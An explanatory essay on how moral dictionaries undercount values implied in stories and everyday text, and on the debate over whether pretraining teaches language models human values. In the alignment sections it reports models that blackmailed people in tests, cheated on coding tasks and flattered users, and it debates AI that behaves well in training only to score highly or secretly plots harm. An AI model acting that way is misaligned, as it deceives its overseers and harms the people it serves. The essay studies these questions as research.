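# Explicit moral vocabulary and the values implied in stories and everyday text

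## Stated values and implied values

Moral vocabulary is the set of words people use to state a moral judgment or name a moral quality, such as "wrong", "fair" or "betray". Much writing conveys values without these words. A fable in which a liar loses his friends teaches honesty whether or not the narrator states a moral, and a sign asking hikers to close the gate implies that the farmer's sheep matter. An implied value is one that a competent reader can infer from a text that does not state it. The reader often infers a norm, which is a shared expectation about how people should act in a situation.

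Researchers often measure the moral content of texts by counting matches with a moral dictionary, a list of words grouped by moral theme. A widely used example, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, is based on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, with later additions. Psychologists published the dictionary in 2009 and used it to compare liberal and conservative sermons, as Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*. Most writing has far less moral vocabulary than sermons do, so a word count can miss moral content that is only implied.

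### Four passages without moral words

All four passages are invented. The first is a scene from a story:

> Tomas told his grandmother that the vase had fallen by itself. She nodded, swept up the pieces and put two plates of cake on the table instead of three. His sister ate hers without looking at him. After a while he said, "I was throwing the ball indoors." His grandmother went back to the kitchen and fetched the third plate.

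A step from a recipe:

> Cut the chicken on its own board, then wash the board and your hands before you touch the salad. Roast until the thickest part reads 74°C, when the meat is safe to eat. Serve the children first, and check their pieces for small bones.

A shop assistant's message in a refund chat:

> I'm sorry your lamp arrived cracked. I've refunded the full price to your card, and you don't need to return the lamp. The refund will show in your order history by Thursday.

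And a plain description of what somebody did:

> When the last bus didn't come, Dana drove the new cleaner home, forty minutes each way. The next day she told the office that she had been going in that direction anyway.

The table shows both the norms a reader would probably infer and the words that match the original Moral Foundations Dictionary, which has one word list for each of five foundations.

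| Passage | Norms a competent reader infers | Dictionary matches |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Own up to damage you have done; a late admission still earns something back; no ball games indoors | None |
| Recipe | Do not make the people you feed ill; take extra trouble for those who cannot check for themselves; serve children first; wash after handling raw meat | "safe" (care), "serve" (authority) |
| Refund | Whoever sells faulty goods bears the loss; take a customer's word on a small matter; apologize on your firm's behalf | "order" (authority) |
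| Description | Help a stranded person even at some cost; do not leave the person you helped feeling in debt | "cleaner" (purity) |

That makes twelve norms and four matches, and three of the matches are accidental. "Serve" and "order" are on the authority list because people serve kings and obey orders, and "cleaner" matches because the purity list includes every word that begins with "clean". Only "safe" is close to a norm that the passage implies, though it describes cooked meat. The story, the one passage that a parent might read to a child for its lesson, scores zero. A researcher who took any match as a sign of moral content would keep the other three passages and discard the story. If Tomas had lied to his mother instead, the story would have scored a point for authority, because "mother" is on that list.

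Longer word lists produce more matches, including more accidental ones. According to *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, the original dictionary has about 32 words per foundation and version 2.0 has about 210. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) gives samples of the added words, including "nurse" under care and "boss" under authority. It also gives samples from a third dictionary, the eMFD, which assigns each word a weight for each foundation. "Throwing" is second among the eMFD's authority words and "pocket" is second among its care words, so this dictionary would find a match in the story after all, because of the ball. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses a dictionary of 3,270 words whose care entries include "safe", "nice" and "beautiful".

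The norms column also has weaknesses. Dana may have played down the favor to spare the cleaner embarrassment, or to keep her colleagues from thinking the two were friends. A reader who settles on the kinder explanation may be putting some of their own norms into the label, which is called annotator projection. Labels can also hide differences between passages. Tomas loses his cake because of his false statement, while Dana's, on the kinder reading, helps make her likable. A reader of both passages would infer that honesty matters more when someone is dodging blame than when they are sparing somebody's feelings. A coder who wrote only "honesty" beside both would leave out that distinction.

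### Stated, signaled and enacted values

A writer can convey that Tomas's lie was wrong at three levels of explicitness. "It was wrong of Tomas to lie about the vase" states the value in moral vocabulary. "Tomas gave his grandmother a shifty answer" signals it through "shifty," which both describes the answer and expresses disapproval of it. The passage itself only enacts the value, through the grandmother leaving out a plate and later fetching it. Values that a text presupposes also belong at this third level. For example, the instruction to check the children's pieces for bones makes sense only if someone cares whether a child chokes.

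Trager and colleagues drew a similar line for their annotators, who labeled Reddit comments and marked each moral sentiment as explicit or implicit. Their coding guide lists a fan's "No matter what, it's [my team] forever!" as an implicit expression of loyalty, though it contains no moral word. Another implicit example calls it "a shame" that skin color and beliefs fuel hatred. The two differ on the scale used here because "shame" is an evaluative word that signals the value, whereas the fan only declares what he will do. Trager and colleagues also warn that a listed word is weak evidence by itself, since "fairly" concerns fairness when people treat everyone fairly but not in "fairly universal".

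Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called the concepts behind words like "shifty" thick. Thick terms such as "cruel" and "generous" both describe and evaluate, while thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" only evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of "selfish", which marks an act as bad in some way but applies only if the act also involves someone putting herself ahead of others to some degree. Williams described thick concepts as both "guided by the world", because whether they apply depends on the facts, and "action-guiding", because when they do apply, that often gives someone a reason to act. R. M. Hare had drawn much the same distinction in 1952, between "primarily" and "secondarily" evaluative words.

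The boundary between stated and signaled values is therefore soft. "Betray" and "cruel" are thick terms, but they are also ordinary moral vocabulary. A workable rule is to call a value stated when the word is usually used to pass a moral verdict, and signaled when the word also gives a description that a speaker might have wanted to give anyway, as with "pushy" or "tactful". Dictionaries cover both groups unevenly. The Stanford entry opens with six thick concepts: kind, courageous, tactful, selfish, boorish and cruel. Only "cruel" appears in the five lists of the original Moral Foundations Dictionary. A count based on those lists can therefore miss values even when writers express them in evaluative words, in addition to values implied without such words.

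Philosophers disagree about whether the description in a thick term can be separated from the evaluation. Some hold that "cruel" combines a neutral description, something like "causes suffering and does not care", with a negative verdict. Opponents reply that no neutral description picks out the same acts, because a person with no grasp of why people object to cruelty could not tell which new cases the word covers. Philosophers also disagree about whether the evaluation is part of the word's meaning or only part of how people generally use it.

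Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who grants that a remark causes offense by indicating lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. But calling a remark "rude" condemns it, so a condemnation seems to follow from a plain description. The usual reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, applies the same inference to "lewd", a word whose values many people reject. If the inference holds, it should follow from "this is an overt sexual display" that the display is lewd, and so bad in a way, yet one can accept the description and refuse to condemn anything. A defender of Foot can answer that a display can be lewd even if someone refuses to call it that, just as a dried plum is a prune even if someone refuses to use the word.

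For someone measuring the values in text, the question is how much evaluation a bare description implies. If Foot is right, a writer who reports that a guest gave offense by showing no respect is already committed to calling the guest rude, and a coder who records disapproval adds nothing to what the writer said. On the critics' view, the coder may have supplied a standard that the writer does not hold. The critics seem much more convincing about "lewd", where readers differ over the standard, than about "cruel". Implied values are probably safest to record where nearly every reader would draw the same inference.

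According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, many philosophers think that the same thick concept can count in favor of a thing in one setting and against it in another. For example, a critic who calls a comedian's act "gloriously rude" is recommending it.

### Moral, conventional and prudential norms

Some evaluations, such as calling a sentence clumsy or a knife good, have little to do with morality. Bennett (2014), in *Avoiding emotivism*, observes that linguists have shown that evaluative meanings pervade ordinary language, but have given very little attention to moral evaluation, as opposed to aesthetic or practical evaluation.

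Norms divide in a similar way. Moral norms, on the usual account, concern harm, rights and fair treatment. Conventional norms, such as which side the fork goes on, hold because a group settled on them, though it could have chosen others. Prudential norms serve the interests of the person who follows them. A norm of one kind can easily become another. Washing the board in the recipe is prudent for a cook who eats alone, but when the cook is also feeding children, it protects them too, and skipping it starts to look like wronging them.

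Psychologists have used experiments to try to distinguish morality from convention. From the mid-1970s, Elliot Turiel and others asked people, often young children, about small transgressions. They asked, for example, whether pushing a child off a swing would still be wrong at a different school, or if the teacher allowed it. According to *Harm, affect, and the moral/conventional distinction* (Kelly and colleagues, 2007), this research reported that people judge moral transgressions, particularly those with a victim, to be serious, wrong in other places too, and wrong whatever an authority says. Researchers thought this pattern existed in all cultures and emerged early in childhood. Kelly and colleagues objected that nearly all the evidence came from schoolyard-type misdeeds. When they asked about harm done by adults, the answers did not support the distinction. That result is disputed because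 some of their questions combined a moral matter with an institution's rules, which Turiel and his followers treat as a separate case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* devotes eight of its sections to debates over whether the distinction exists, what it consists in and why it matters. Sackris thinks moral judgment is probably not the product of any distinctive mental process, and argues that, if so, the distinction loses its significance.

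Anyone measuring how much moral text there is still has to draw the line somewhere, and the result depends heavily on where. A coder who looks for norms of any kind marks all four passages above. A stricter coder, who reads the recipe as practical cooking advice and the refund as store policy, marks only the story and Dana's drive. A coder who requires moral vocabulary marks none. All three understand the passages correctly, but their definitions put the prevalence of moral text, meaning its share of the collection, at 100, 50 and 0 percent.

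In larger collections, too, the number of moral comments depends on how a study defines morality. Trager and colleagues had at least three trained annotators label each of 16,123 Reddit comments, using a version of Moral Foundations Theory that has six foundations because it splits fairness into equality and proportionality. By majority vote, the annotators labeled 10,220 comments non-moral, which leaves about 5,900. But 2,414 comments were labeled "thin morality", meaning a moral judgment tied to none of the six foundations, such as "John is a good man." A study that recognized only the foundations could therefore count up to about two fifths fewer moral comments. Neither total measures how common moral talk is on Reddit, because the researchers deliberately oversampled comments that looked moral.

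### Pretraining and base models

These distinctions matter for language models because of how developers train them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. The result is a base model, which can continue a document in many styles but hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. In the later stages, called post-training, developers use examples and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* that researchers can inspect pretrained language models for moral tendencies already present in the pretraining data.

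Some people who study AI argue that pretraining already gives models a rich knowledge of human values. The amount of moral content in the corpus is part of the evidence for or against this claim. If writers mostly enact or presuppose their values rather than state them, counting moral words will underestimate that content.

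## The claim that pretraining teaches human values

For a long time it was unclear how anyone would teach an AI system human values. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) says the problem changed when pretraining on human text became the dominant method, because models then absorbed values from what people write. Some researchers conclude that alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, is much easier than it once seemed.

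### Values almost for free

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that models learn values largely as a by-product of unsupervised learning, which uses raw data without labels or rewards. He considered values simple compared with the skill of getting things done in a complicated world. He also argued that data about the world in general contains ample material for learning them, because "humans love to discuss values".

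Millidge supports this claim partly by pointing to reward models, which developers use in post-training to score another model's outputs in place of a human judge. A reward model is often a small component added to a pretrained model. If such a small addition is enough, the pretrained model has presumably already learned most of what is needed to tell good outputs from bad ones. Millidge also argues that judging is usually easier than doing, since checking a proof takes less effort than finding one. He adds that young children know what they want long before they can do much to get it.

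The comparison with children seems weak, because a toddler who knows that he wants his sister's cake hasn't learned anything about fairness. The point about reward models is better, but if pretraining gives them good judgment with little extra work, it gives them skewed judgment too. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that developers start reward models from language models, and that the reward models take over value biases along with everything else.

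Millidge expects ample data because people discuss values explicitly, as in sermons, advice columns and online arguments. A low count of moral vocabulary would seem to weaken this argument, but the data could still be ample because stories can teach values too. A model that learns to predict what the grandmother in a story does with the third plate after Tomas admits to breaking the vase is also learning something about honesty, even though no character discusses values.

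Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a related argument in the "Values are easy to learn" section of their essay "AI is easy to control" (2023). A critical reply, *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, quotes several passages from that section. Pope and Belrose argue that values can't be very complex because they are "shared and understood by almost everyone in a society". Science can keep growing more complex because people divide the work among specialists, but values must stay "simple enough to be learned by children within a few years". They add that an AI that learned morality first would "want to help us ensure it stays moral" as it became more powerful.

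This version requires less of the corpus than Millidge's, since a model needs relatively little text to learn something simple. But it holds only if values are simple for the system learning them, and children may be poor evidence that they are simple for a language model. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, objected to another part of the essay, arguing that humans have innate drives to fit into their culture and imitate role models. In his view, parents deserve about as much credit for an adult's kindness as for the adult's four-chambered heart. If Byrnes is even partly right, children learn values quickly because evolution gave them a head start that a language model doesn't have. The model does get vastly more words than any child hears, which may or may not make up for it.

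### Four premises

Undercounting implied values affects only some parts of this claim. The claim depends on four premises, any of which could be false while the others are true.

| Premise | What has to be true | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The corpus contains enough value-laden text | The prevalence of stated and implied values in samples of training text |
| Direction | The text shows which conduct people approve of | How approved and disapproved conduct turns out in stories, and how people in the text react to it |
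| Agreement | The norms are consistent enough to learn | Whether readers infer the same norm from a passage, and how often norms from different sources conflict |
| Uptake | The model comes to act on the values, as well as predicting them | What models do after different kinds of training, as opposed to how they answer questions about morality |

Millidge's remark about discussion is an argument for quantity, while Pope and Belrose argue mainly for agreement and uptake. An older essay, *Alignment by Default*, split the question more coarsely into whether a powerful unsupervised learner would learn human values and whether further training would put them to use. Its author gave AI only about a 10 percent chance of ending up aligned "by default" in this way.

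Word counts bear most directly on the premise about quantity, which is probably the easiest of the four to satisfy. If a corpus has ten trillion words and only one in a thousand belongs to an explicit discussion of right and wrong, the corpus still has ten billion words of such discussion. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than two centuries to read them. So a model may see plenty of moral discussion even if people seldom moralize in everyday life.

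If stories and everyday text imply many values, they would mainly help by covering situations that explicit moral writing leaves out. People moralize about adultery and taxes more than about how to tell a customer that a lamp is out of stock, but a model that works as an assistant spends much of its time on routine tasks like that. Stories, instructions and service chats could supply norms for these tasks. They can't supply values that people never write down in any form, and no count of text can include those values.

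It is harder for a model to learn whether people approve of the behavior it reads about. Even a million accounts of lying won't teach it that people disapprove of lying unless something in the text indicates this. Moral vocabulary does so directly. When a text only implies a value, the model has to infer it from what happens next, as with the grandmother's plates. If what happens next consistently reflects people's values, these texts would give a model a huge number of worked examples, including details that a bare rule leaves out, such as how much trust a late confession restores. If it doesn't, adding more text won't help. Plenty of writing describes misconduct that benefits the person who commits it, and a model can learn how to write an email as well from a scammer's message as from a shop assistant's apology.

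Another difficulty is that even many examples of how people behave might not determine how a model behaves when it is acting as an AI. A model might learn from the text that shop assistants should be honest, but learn something quite different about machines. *Alignment Pretraining* found that the way pretraining text portrays AI systems affects how well models trained on that text behave.

Pope and Belrose's point about shared values concerns one society at a time. A child usually grows up in one society, while a pretraining corpus mixes text from many societies and several centuries. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that someone raised in a culture where everybody considers lending money at interest immoral will almost certainly come to think so too. That seems right, but it depends on everybody agreeing, whereas the internet contains both medieval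 condemnations of usury and advertisements for mortgages.

In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) criticizes most earlier alignment work for assuming, as a simplification, that preferences are monolithic. A corpus could look more uniform in its implied values than in its moral debates, because people tend to argue about morality where they disagree. Hardly anyone writes an opinion piece in favor of washing your hands after touching raw chicken, but thousands of recipes are written on the assumption that the cook doesn't want to make anyone ill.

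Yet implied norms can also conflict without anyone mentioning it. One recipe has the cook serve the children first, while a recipe from another household might start with the grandparents. A model can learn which norm belongs to which setting, much as it learns that British and American writers spell differently. It then has a catalog of people's values, but someone still has to choose among them. Millidge concedes this and leaves open whether developers should combine many people's preferences or adopt a set of universal values.

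### Knowing and caring

The two sides disagree most about whether an AI will adopt the human values it learns about. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Nate Soares (2023) accused that essay of conflating the claim that an AI will be able to figure out what humans want with the claim that it will care. Soares wrote that the first was never under dispute, but said of the second, "not by default; that's the hard bit".

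Soares explains the difference with an analogy to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans understood where babies come from but invented birth control because they wanted other things. Soares similarly expects an AI to predict easily what its developers wanted, but to care about other things that match it only while conditions resemble training.

Soares also imagines training an AI on a detailed record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts. The AI might reproduce von Neumann's style of reasoning perfectly, then use it to work out that it isn't human and that its motives differ from those of the people using it. Soares concludes that a pattern of thought learned from people can lead to different results in a mind with different motives. This example poses a problem for the idea that models learn human values from what text implies, because the imagined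 AI has different motives despite training on an extremely rich record of human thinking.

Pope replied in the comments that Soares had missed the point, which was the order in which an AI learns things and how easily values, compared with other features, become a basis for its decisions. Pope wrote that human values are "easy features to learn / internalize / hook up to decision making". He concluded that, as AI systems become better learners, an aligned one should arrive before one capable of destroying civilization. He also rejected the analogy with evolution, because he attributes evolution's results to details that machine learning doesn't share. The exchange was bad-tempered, and both admitted to having only skimmed the other's writing.

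Pope's correction is a fair reading of the essay. But even if a feature is easy to connect to decisions, training may not connect it in the way one hopes. Con artists, for example, usually understand very well what their victims consider honest, and they use that understanding to decide how to deceive them.

Learning order also helps only if the values learned first survive later training, and *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argues that they might not. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train models, repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score. The reply contends that as training produces more general planning ability, nothing in this procedure favors preserving the goals of earlier, cruder mechanisms, because a capable planner can score well with many different goals. It could behave well in training merely as a means to a high score.

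Pope and Belrose partly answered this in the original essay, arguing that if an AI were secretly planning to kill you, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the machinery behind the plot and reuse it for something that improves performance. Byrnes responded that humans can harbor a secret desire for years while thinking millions of other thoughts, so the argument at least doesn't apply to brains. How far it applies to language models is an empirical question that more text with implied values wouldn't settle.

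Knowing about a value and caring about it are harder to tell apart in a base model than in a person. Byrnes points out that after pretraining a language model outputs exactly what it expects to see, so there is no straightforward difference between its expecting the next word and wanting it. For such a model, predicting how a decent shop assistant would apologize is the same act as writing the apology. Text that enacts values may therefore have an advantage over text that states them, since learning to continue refund chats can enable a model to answer a customer honestly, whereas learning to continue "Honesty is important because" can enable it to write an essay. A model can also learn to continue scams, and whether a base model produces a scam or an honest answer depends largely on the document it is continuing.

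Byrnes thinks that human brains do separate expectation from desire, and that the essay's argument wouldn't apply to future AI built more like a brain. Belrose said the separation isn't clean even in people, who mix up beliefs and desires all the time. Another commenter gave the example of police officers who shoot a suspect after he has surrendered because they have focused so hard on one possible outcome that they act it out anyway. The example suggests that prediction can drive action without much wanting, which gives little reassurance about how a system that mainly predicts will act under pressure.

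*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) compared versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from successive stages of its training, all of which the developers had released. The researchers gave each version 43,960 queries, each of which implicitly set two values against each other from a list of 265. A second language model graded how strongly each answer favored or opposed the two values, and the researchers combined these grades into a ranking of the values.

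They describe the base model as "unsafe". They expected this because a system that simply predicts the next word will go along with harmful requests. Training on example answers made the model safer. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then made it less safe, and a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards verifiably correct answers, changed little.

This is some evidence against the idea that models easily pick up values from pretraining. Whatever values the corpus contained, training on it didn't make the base model act on the ones the researchers call safe. But the test partly measures how often a model refuses. The researchers found that for some values the top-scoring answers were consistently refusals, so a model that often refuses will seem to hold those values strongly. Refusing a stranger's dangerous request is also only a small part of human morality, and a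 base model hasn't been trained to take the role of the one who refuses.

### One ethics class

Thomas Larsen, another AI researcher, compares current alignment methods to a high-school ethics class. Taking such a class rarely changes how people live. But children who go to Catholic school and Sunday school, and whose parents constantly talk to them about Catholic morality, often become committed Catholics. Larsen says alignment training resembles the ethics class because the vast majority of a model's training is "extremely unrelated" to ethics. Most of it consists of predicting text and solving problems in subjects such as coding and math.

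This is true of pretraining only if we count just the text that is about ethics and leave out things like recipes and refund chats. Larsen's own example of a successful upbringing, a Catholic childhood, surely depends on more than explicit teaching. It includes a good deal of doctrine, but also what happens at home when a child lies about a broken vase.

Larsen is right about coding and math problems by almost any measure. Programmers may follow norms about writing code that colleagues can read, but a problem that rewards only the correct answer contains little about how to treat people.

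Larsen is less concerned with the share of training than with which training taught the model to do long tasks, because he suspects that the habits guiding it through those tasks will come from that training. If it was reinforcement learning on code, the many examples of considerate shop assistants in a corpus may matter much less than the corpus's size suggests. Counting implied values generously would weaken Larsen's comparison with the ethics class, but not this argument.

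### Positions in 2025 and 2026

More recent statements of the optimistic view differ in how much they claim. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, told Transformer that pretraining on human data yields something that "understands human values fairly innately now". This could be true even if Soares is right, because a model can understand values without adopting them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, goes further and writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining. Garriga-Alonso also argues for a stronger conclusion in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, where he describes today's AIs as "really nice and somewhat naive" and holds that intent alignment "is basically happening", though he isn't fully convinced.

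In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that OpenAI's GPT-4 may merely understand or predict human morality without caring about it. He finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that alignment generalizes well, much as it would in a human, though he adds that this doesn't immediately show that smarter-than-human systems will be easy to align. Barnett rightly treats good behavior in many situations as evidence, but that evidence does little to counter Soares's view, which also predicts good behavior in conditions close to training.

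In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask whether training on human data makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts, and answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting their typos, which makes success astronomically more likely but still astronomically unlikely. They accept that human text makes concepts like friendship and kindness salient to a model, and that drives loosely related to those concepts might even persist in a superintelligence, but argue that "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target".

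The analogy assumes what it needs to prove, that the target is as small as a page of *Hamlet* among random strings. Barnett and colleagues reply that training data and behavior are much more closely related than the analogy implies. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts every part of a neural network. They think gradient descent is more like the way people learn from their upbringing.

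Both sides also cite the same bad behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares see alien drives in models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is distinctly human, and rare. They seem right that blackmail and flattery are human, but this gives only limited support to the hope that pretraining teaches good values. If models learn human conduct from human text, they can learn the bad along with the good, and more implied values help only to the extent that the text also shows which conduct is good.

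Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic about imitation itself. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause extinction, including one that it might only pretend to be aligned, and explain why they think each fails. Their conclusion is about systems that learn by imitation, and it is less clear what it implies for assistants that first learn by imitation and then go through long training with rewards.

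## Counting moral words

To score a text with a moral dictionary, a program splits the text into words, looks each one up, and adds a point to every foundation whose list contains it. "Deceive", for example, may count toward loyalty. Researchers usually divide the points by the length of the text, so two loyalty words in a 50-word comment give a loyalty score of 4 percent. To estimate how common moral text is, they also need a cutoff. The simplest is to treat any text with at least one match as having moral content.

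Word counting needs no training data, and anyone can check which words produced a score. According to *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, it remains the most popular way to detect moral foundations automatically. But the scores depend on the word list, and the three most widely used lists have quite different origins.

### Three dictionaries

Psychologists wrote the original Moral Foundations Dictionary by hand. According to *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2021), they listed typical words for each foundation, added synonyms, antonyms and related terms, and then removed words that didn't seem to belong. Each foundation has virtue words, such as "justice", and vice words, such as "injustice". A separate list for general morality includes "wrong", "evil" and "good", so a researcher who uses only the foundation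 lists misses some of the plainest moral words in English. Kennedy and colleagues count 295 words and stems, while the Mformer researchers count nearly 600 words, probably because one stem can stand for several words.

Version 2.0 extends expert-written word lists with a word embedding, which represents words as points in a mathematical space, with words used in similar contexts close together. Adding neighbors of the listed words brought the total to more than 2,000. Neighbors often share a subject without sharing a moral meaning, which may be why "nurse" counts toward care.

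For the extended dictionary, or eMFD, hundreds of crowd workers highlighted the parts of news articles that they thought expressed a given foundation. *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary* reports that this produced a list of 3,270 words, each with the probability that a reader had highlighted it for each foundation. These probabilities reflect where a word appeared in the news as well as what it means. "Throwing" presumably ranks so high for authority because news stories report people throwing things at the police.

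The eMFD also needs a different scoring rule. The Mformer researchers averaged the weights of the matching words, rather than dividing their sum by the length of the text. A long text with one strongly weighted word can therefore score as high as a text full of such words. The score may show which foundations a text leans toward, but it is a poor measure of how much moral language the text contains.

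### Faults in the lists

The dictionaries share fewer words than one would expect if they measured the same thing. The Mformer researchers found 281 words in both the original dictionary and version 2.0, which is 47.5 percent of the original and 13.8 percent of version 2.0. Of the words in the eMFD, 89.5 percent appear in neither of the others. A longer list should contain words that a shorter one lacks, but that doesn't explain why more than half of the original's words are missing from version 2.0, which is several times longer.

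Some gaps are missing forms of words already on the list. Version 2.0 includes "desecrate", "desecrates", "desecrated" and "desecrating", but it includes "deify" without "deified". A program can reduce this problem by converting every word to its base form before looking it up. It would still need a rule for "bully", which can be a noun, a verb or an old-fashioned adjective meaning "excellent".

Other faults come from the judgment of the people who wrote the lists. Version 2.0 counts "father" toward authority and "mother" toward care, so a post about a strict mother and an affectionate father gets an authority point for the father and a care point for the mother, the reverse of what it describes. This resembles annotator projection, but it happens before anyone has read the text.

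Longer texts also produce more matches. In the texts the Mformer researchers examined, the correlation between a text's length and its number of matches was 0.59 for the original dictionary, 0.72 for version 2.0 and 0.98 for the eMFD, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Counting eMFD matches is therefore almost the same as counting words. The strong correlations disappeared when the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

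That adjustment doesn't help anyone who treats a single match as a sign of moral content. Suppose each word in a non-moral text has a 1-in-500 chance of matching by accident. A 25-word comment then has about a 5 percent chance of at least one accidental match, and a 250-word page has about a 39 percent chance. The Mformer paper reports a case in which a dictionary detected authority in a 140-word post because the word "refuse" appeared once.

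These faults may also make results unstable. Kennedy and colleagues note that when another researcher tried to replicate the original finding about liberal and conservative sermons, the results only partly supported it.

### Word counts and trained classifiers

*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* compares the dictionaries with several alternatives on the same texts. The researchers combined 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that people had labeled for moral foundations, and held back a tenth of them for testing. They counted a foundation as present if at least one annotator had marked it. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method scores a random text with the foundation higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

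| Method | How it works | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Compares the average position of a text's words with that of a few seed words | 0.51–0.59 |
| Word counts | Count matches with one of the three dictionaries | Between the methods above and below |
| Logistic regression | Learns from labeled texts, using a language model's numerical summary of each | 0.76–0.81 |
| Mformer | Retrains a whole language model on labeled texts | 0.83–0.85 |

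Newer dictionaries tended to do better than older ones, but all of them did worse than the two methods that learn from labeled examples. Those methods had an advantage because they were trained on texts from the same sources as the test texts, labeled by the same people. But Mformer also scored highest in nearly every comparison on four other datasets. One of these consists of rules of thumb about how people should act, such as "People should temper honesty with compassion", yet word counts often did only slightly better than chance at detecting which foundations applied to them.

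The choice of method can change a study's conclusions. Researchers earlier used version 2.0 of the dictionary to study a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In posts about family and marriage, every foundation except fairness looked prominent. When the Mformer researchers repeated the analysis with their classifier, only loyalty stood out. The results differed for most of the forum's 47 topics.

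Even with a better classifier, the measured share of moral text depends on the score at which researchers choose to count a text as moral. In another study of the same forum, the Mformer researchers counted the top-scoring 20 percent of posts for each foundation as containing it. This was reasonable for comparing judgments of the same conflict, but it fixed the prevalence of every foundation at 20 percent.

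### Predicting what an author values

Kennedy and colleagues tested dictionaries against the writers' own values instead of annotators' labels. They recruited 2,691 people who shared their Facebook posts and completed a 30-item questionnaire about the five moral foundations. These people shared 107,798 posts, with an average of 1,158 words per person. The researchers then tried to predict each person's questionnaire scores, first from the dictionary words the person used and then from all of the person's language. Their most successful method for predicting from all of the language was BERT, a language model that represents words in context.

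The table shows the percentage of the variation between people that each method explained. A method that explained 0 percent would do no better than predicting the average score for everyone.

| Method | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Version 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| All language, using BERT | 8.8 | 3.2 | 11.7 | 18.8 | 20.9 |

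Moral words reveal little about what a person values, considerably less than the rest of the person's language does. Even BERT left most of the variation unexplained. This may be partly due to the questionnaire, whose fairness items were the least consistent with one another.

Predicting an author's values from Facebook posts is different from finding the values that the posts express. Kennedy and colleagues found that people who cared more about purity swore less and wrote less about sex. The absence of swearing is a useful clue about the author, but a post about a bus timetable doesn't express purity just because it contains no swear words. People who cared more about loyalty wrote more about team sports. "What a game last night!" might help to identify such a person, but it doesn't imply that anyone ought to be loyal. These findings therefore don't show that word counts miss most of the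 moral content in the posts.

Age and sex could also account for some of BERT's success, since both were related to how people used moral words. Women used care words at a higher rate, for example, and men used more authority words.

Writers can also use moral vocabulary without expressing their own values. A court reporter might write that a jury convicted a man of betraying his country, whatever the reporter thinks about loyalty. In the Facebook data, people who valued loyalty or authority more didn't use more of the corresponding virtue words, though people who valued care, fairness or purity more did.

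What a text expresses matters more to the debate about pretraining than what it reveals about its author. A language model may learn that people who mention church rarely swear, but this teaches it little about how to treat anyone. Still, Kennedy and colleagues' results make it hard to defend using moral word counts to measure people's moral concerns, a practice they say earlier research took for granted.

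### How errors distort a count

To estimate how far a word count is from the true prevalence, one needs two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of moral texts that the dictionary catches, and specificity is the share of non-moral texts that it correctly leaves out. The texts it flags are the moral ones it catches plus the non-moral ones it flags by mistake, so:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

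Suppose, as an illustration, that a dictionary has a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.95. In a collection of 10,000 texts, of which 3,000 are moral, it correctly flags 900 of the moral texts and wrongly flags 350 of the other 7,000. It therefore counts 12.5 percent of the collection as moral, when the true share is 30 percent.

Suppose only 300 of the 10,000 texts are moral. The dictionary correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 485 of the other 9,700. The observed share is 5.75 percent, almost twice the true 3 percent, and about five in six of the flagged texts have no moral content. The same dictionary therefore undercounts moral texts when they are common in a collection and overcounts them when they are rare.

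The two errors cancel when the dictionary misses as many moral texts as it wrongly flags non-moral ones. For this dictionary, that happens when about 6.7 percent of the texts are moral. If the true share is higher, the dictionary undercounts. This would happen with fairy tales, which some researchers have studied using dictionaries, if most of them carry a moral. If the true share is lower, the dictionary overcounts, which matters if moral language is as scarce in everyday communication as *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* suggests.

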